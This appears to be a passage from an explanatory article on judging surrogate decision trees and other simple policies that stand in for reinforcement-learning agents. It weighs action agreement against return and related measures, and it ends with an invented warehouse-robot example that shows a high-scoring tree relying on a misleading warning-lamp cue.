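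A surrogate with high agreement can point to possible faults in the original. The SCoBots tree raised a suspicion about the opponent's paddle, which the altered game then supported. If the surrogate's return is low, many of these leads will be false, because the failures may be its own. Even the toy Pong tree, which played perfectly in tests, could miss the ball from a starting position where the network did not. A surrogate with low agreement and high return reveals a mistake in the original wherever the surrogate's action is worth more than the original's, as in room 20 of the walk with coins. Finding the mistake requires comparing the two actions, because the surrogate's rules show only the better choice. A surrogate that is poor on both scores may also beat the original in a few states, but those states are hard to find among its errors.

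Every entry in the proofs column is "No" because a proof covers every state in its scope, while both scores are averages over a sample. The proof that the repaired Pong tree never misses therefore doesn't cover the network. A proof about a surrogate is still valuable if the surrogate will replace the original.

Neither score shows how the original reaches its decisions. In the corridor with the yellow lamp, two trees that tested different colors were both perfect surrogates for the same policy. Surrogates with low agreement, such as the re-optimized arm controller that turned its motor one way throughout an episode, don't even describe the original's behavior.

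Two policies that act identically can still have different importance scores for their inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction, where a road sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. Agent A follows the direction and turns at random if it can't see it. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". With the whole sign visible, the two act identically. Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the inputs by measuring what each adds to every combination of the others. For the right turn, agent A's direction input gets 0.5 and its distance input gets 0, while agent B's inputs get 0.25 each. The difference comes entirely from what the agents do when part of the sign is hidden.

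When nobody knows how an agent acts with a missing input, Beechey and colleagues average its actions over the states in its episodes that have the same known inputs. In the corridor, red and green always coincide, so this method would give each color half the credit for all three policies, including the one that ignores green. An alternative they discuss fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones. It gives no credit to an input the policy never uses, but it has to query the policy in states that never occur, such as red light on the right and green on the left.

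### Which score should come first

For one LunarLander agent, Qian and colleagues' decision tree matched 78.0% of the agent's actions and earned 45.6% of its return. Their logistic regression, which compares weighted sums of the inputs, matched 73.0% and earned 198.4%. They therefore treat return as the primary measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic, which is sensible if the regression is going to fly the lander. But they also want a surrogate to reflect the agent's actual behavior, and one that earns twice as much (assuming the agent's return was positive) must do something important differently. The tree is a slightly better guide to what the agent does because it matches more of the agent's actions.

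Liu and colleagues prioritize agreement because a rule that leads to a different action can't explain the agent's action. In one StarCraft II battle, they found that VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time. Their own method assumes that two systems are equivalent if they produce the same sequences of states and actions in a finite number of runs, which they call policy equivalence. They acknowledge that two systems can produce the same results through different processes. Agreement is also weak evidence that the surrogate gets the important decisions right, as the widely different win rates in their eight-marine battle showed.

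Weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses mainly serves people who care about return, as surrogate B's perfect weighted score showed. The weights can also be wrong, because they usually come from a network's estimates of Q-values. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) describes such an estimate for a one-state problem with actions between −5 and 5, trained only on actions between −3 and 0. It overestimated the value of actions outside the data. A surrogate's disagreements often involve actions that the original seldom takes, so the estimated loss is least reliable where the score uses it. Running the task from the state where the two disagree, with the surrogate choosing the first action and the original the rest, avoids this problem.

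Several measures side by side avoid having to choose a winner. Dahlin and colleagues report return, agreement, the number of adjustable parameters, and an error between value functions. For the last, they start the network and the surrogate from the same m states, estimate the return from each state, and compute

$$\frac{1}{\max_s|\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\big(\hat V_{\pi}(s)-\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s)\big)^2}.$$

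A surrogate that earns 10 points more than the network from half the states and 10 fewer from the rest has the same average return, but this error isn't zero. The error still measures only results, so it would be zero for Surrogate B, which reaches the end from every room, just as the original does.

The CartPole experiment shows that the measures can be only loosely related. The network had 38,531 parameters and always earned the maximum return of 200. Value error was measured from 625 starting states, and agreement on a grid of 10,000. For ordinary trees, agreement hardly changed with depth. Every tree except the one with three levels reached 200, including one with only three tests. Value error generally kept falling up to eight levels, so the deeper trees' results from unusual starting states were closer to the network's. The ordinary return didn't reflect this improvement.

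For soft trees, like those of Ding and colleagues, agreement was highest at nine levels, but the ones listed as reaching a reward of 200 have two to five levels, or seven. The paper's discussion describes a closer match between the two scores, which is hard to reconcile with that list. The grid is also an odd sample. It covers every cart position and pole angle that doesn't end the episode, but only velocities between −0.05 and 0.05, even though a single push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2.

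On MountainCar, agreement predicted return better than value error did. In a racing game, surrogates with validation agreement of up to about 60% were useless for driving, while some models matched the network on both agreement and return. On the set of three tracks, the simplest of these compared the screen with about 1,000 training images (28% of them) to make each decision, so few people would call it readable. A parameter count helps identify such cases, but Kohler and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability, so claims about it depend on the definition.

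A longer list of measures helps only if readers know what each term means. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) uses "surrogate" for a scoring function, not a stand-in policy. An evolutionary search changes an agent's starting state to produce informative demonstrations, and the function scores them by their variety and by how certain the agent's behavior is. "Fidelity" in this paper refers to the spread of returns across the demonstrations, not to matching actions. The method is still relevant here because altered starting states can expose behavior that the usual ones do not reveal.

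Beechey and colleagues distinguish between behavior, outcomes and predictions, which makes the dispute easier to settle. In their example, a car follows a sign at a junction where turning left instead would be an equally long route to the destination, so the sign influences the car's behavior but not the distance it travels. At later junctions, the distances on the signs don't affect a car that follows only directions, but they help an observer predict how far it still has to go. Agreement measures how well a surrogate reproduces behavior, and return measures an outcome. A model that forecasts the agent's return is a third kind of surrogate and may rely on inputs the agent ignores. No single measure can be primary for every purpose.

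### Must an imperfect explanation mislead?

Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects to this whole approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original and make the original unnecessary. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a person who doesn't know which cases those are can't trust it in any particular one. Rudin adds that even an explanation with nearly identical outputs may use completely different features. Rudin recommends training an interpretable model from the start, as Vos and Verwer do with their trees.

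In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) defends approximate explanations by comparing them to idealized models in science, which misrepresent their subjects in some respects but still provide real understanding. For example, a model of a frictionless slope is useful for some calculations but not for designing brakes.

Whether the defense succeeds depends on how the surrogate is used. Someone predicting the network's next action can tolerate a known error rate, especially if the errors occur in identifiable states. In a safety proof, a wrong action in even one state can invalidate the conclusion. Rudin's point about features is harder to answer, because higher agreement on the same states does not address it.

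### What to compare a score with

An agreement score means little without a baseline, which should be at least the score of the best constant policy. In *XRL-Bench*'s (2024) Flappy Bird data, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. A surrogate that never flaps would agree with it about 91% of the time, even though its bird would fall to the ground. A policy that picks among four actions at random agrees with any original 25% of the time, so beating it means even less. For return, however, a random policy is a useful zero point.

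A more demanding comparison uses a copy of the original, retrained with a new random seed. If the copy matches the original in 85% of states and the surrogate matches it in 95%, the surrogate has captured something specific to the original network. If the surrogate matches it in only 80%, the copy is the better predictor, and the surrogate's rules may describe what any competent policy does in this task.

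Retrained copies of a policy can differ greatly. Hussing and colleagues trained two algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Returns were high, but the Kullback–Leibler divergences between runs were very large. This measure can exaggerate differences between policies that choose forces with little randomness. For example, if two policies draw forces from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.01 and means 0.1 apart, the divergence is 50. But the runs also moved in visibly different ways. From the same starting state, one simulated cheetah began with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

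Copies of an agent can also agree without having learned the same thing. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports an experiment that trained copies of an agent on Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout and rounded their Q-values to a fixed grid. Rounding increased agreement between the copies, but the Breakout agents had low returns and sometimes agreed on wrong actions. Rounding creates ties between actions, and copies that break ties the same way will match. Adding regularization, which discourages extreme weights, restored the return and kept the agreement.

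A surrogate's return should also be compared with how much the original's return varies between tests. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot-arm policies trained on human demonstrations. Twelve times, the researchers ran the same trained policy twice on the same ten object placements, and they found that a policy's score can change between runs. Copies of one type of policy trained with different seeds differed no more than chance allowed, while copies of another type differed in whether the arm started moving at all. A gap in return between a surrogate and its original needs explaining only if it is larger than the gap between two tests of the original.

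The original policy may also change from one training update to the next. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared agents for 15 Atari games before and after a single update. The preferred action changed in about 9% of states for one algorithm and 6% for another. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where play was arguably optimal.

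Schaul and colleagues explain how this is possible by considering all policies that have the same value in every state. They measure the size of this set by the largest share of states in which two of its members differ. In the 100 rooms, the share is 99%, because every room except room 50 allows either door. Most of the changes in the Atari agents were between actions with different effects, but churn fell when they used a method that widens the gap between the best action's value and the others. This suggests that many changes occur where the values are nearly tied.

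A surrogate that matches one of these late-stage agents in 95% of states is therefore about as close to it as the agent's own next version, so it is less surprising that the other 5% may not affect return. The surrogate's errors can still matter, because the network stops changing once training ends and a tree's errors may all fall in one kind of critical state. The figures come from states stored during training, so a comparison should use the same kind of states. Because of churn, an explanation of individual actions may be out of date after further training.

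*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) also found clear churn in PPO. A penalty on unnecessary changes reduced the churn and usually improved return on simulated robots. The amount of churn depends on the training method, so researchers using it as a reference level have to measure it for their own agent.

### Diagnosing scores that disagree

When one score is high and the other low, five checks can help find the reason. This example and its numbers are invented. A network drives a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 100 for delivering a crate and nothing otherwise. Researchers record 100 50-step episodes of the network and compare it with a decision tree fitted to other episodes. The tree matches 97.6% of the network's actions. The network delivers the crate in 96 episodes, but the tree delivers it in 61 from the same starting positions.

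The test states and the action frequencies are worth checking. The states come from the network's own episodes, so they include few recoveries from mistakes, and the network takes some actions in them more often than others.

| Network's action | States | Matched by the tree | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4,000 | 3,980 | 99.5% |
| Left | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Right | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |
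| Brake | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A policy that always drives forward would agree with the original in 80% of states. The tree's class-balanced agreement is 79% because it misses most of the braking.

To measure agreement on the surrogate's own states, the researchers let the tree control the robot and record what the network would do in each state the tree reaches. Agreement falls from 97.6% to 88%. The tree gets into situations that are rare in the recordings, such as stopping too close to another robot, and makes more errors there. If agreement had stayed near 97.6%, a single serious mistake per episode, as in room 50, would have been a likelier explanation.

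The researchers replay the 100 episodes with the same starting positions and the same movements by other robots to find where the tree and the network first diverge. In 28 episodes, the tree never departs from the network. In 50, its first departure is a failure to brake, and in 22 it is a difference in steering or timing. Until the first departure, both policies have been in the same states, so an earlier error by the tree can't have caused it.

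**A divergence's advantage measures its effect on reward.** From each state where the two first diverge, the tree chooses one action and the network finishes the episode. Over many repeated runs, a missed brake loses 60 points on average and the other differences lose 0.5. Averaged over all 100 episodes, missed brakes account for 30 points per episode and the other differences for 0.1. The total gap is 35 points. By the advantage identity, later disagreements should account for the remaining 5, although with 100 episodes the gap itself is uncertain by about ten points either way. If the first divergences had lost few points, the researchers would have measured the next ones along the tree's path.

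The tree predicts the network's steering well but its braking poorly, and it is unfit to replace the network. The researchers add more braking states to the training data and fit a new tree, which matches 99.5% of the network's actions and delivers the crate in 95 episodes. The new tree brakes when the warning lamp on a crossing robot is lit.

In the recordings, the lamp was lit whenever a robot crossed, so the network could be responding to either. To find out which, the researchers switch off the lamp for 100 robot crossings. The network still brakes at 97 of them, and the new tree at none. They then place a lit lamp beside an empty crossing 100 times. The network drives on in 98 cases, while the tree brakes every time. The network responds to the robot, so the new tree's explanation for the braking is wrong even though both of its scores are high.
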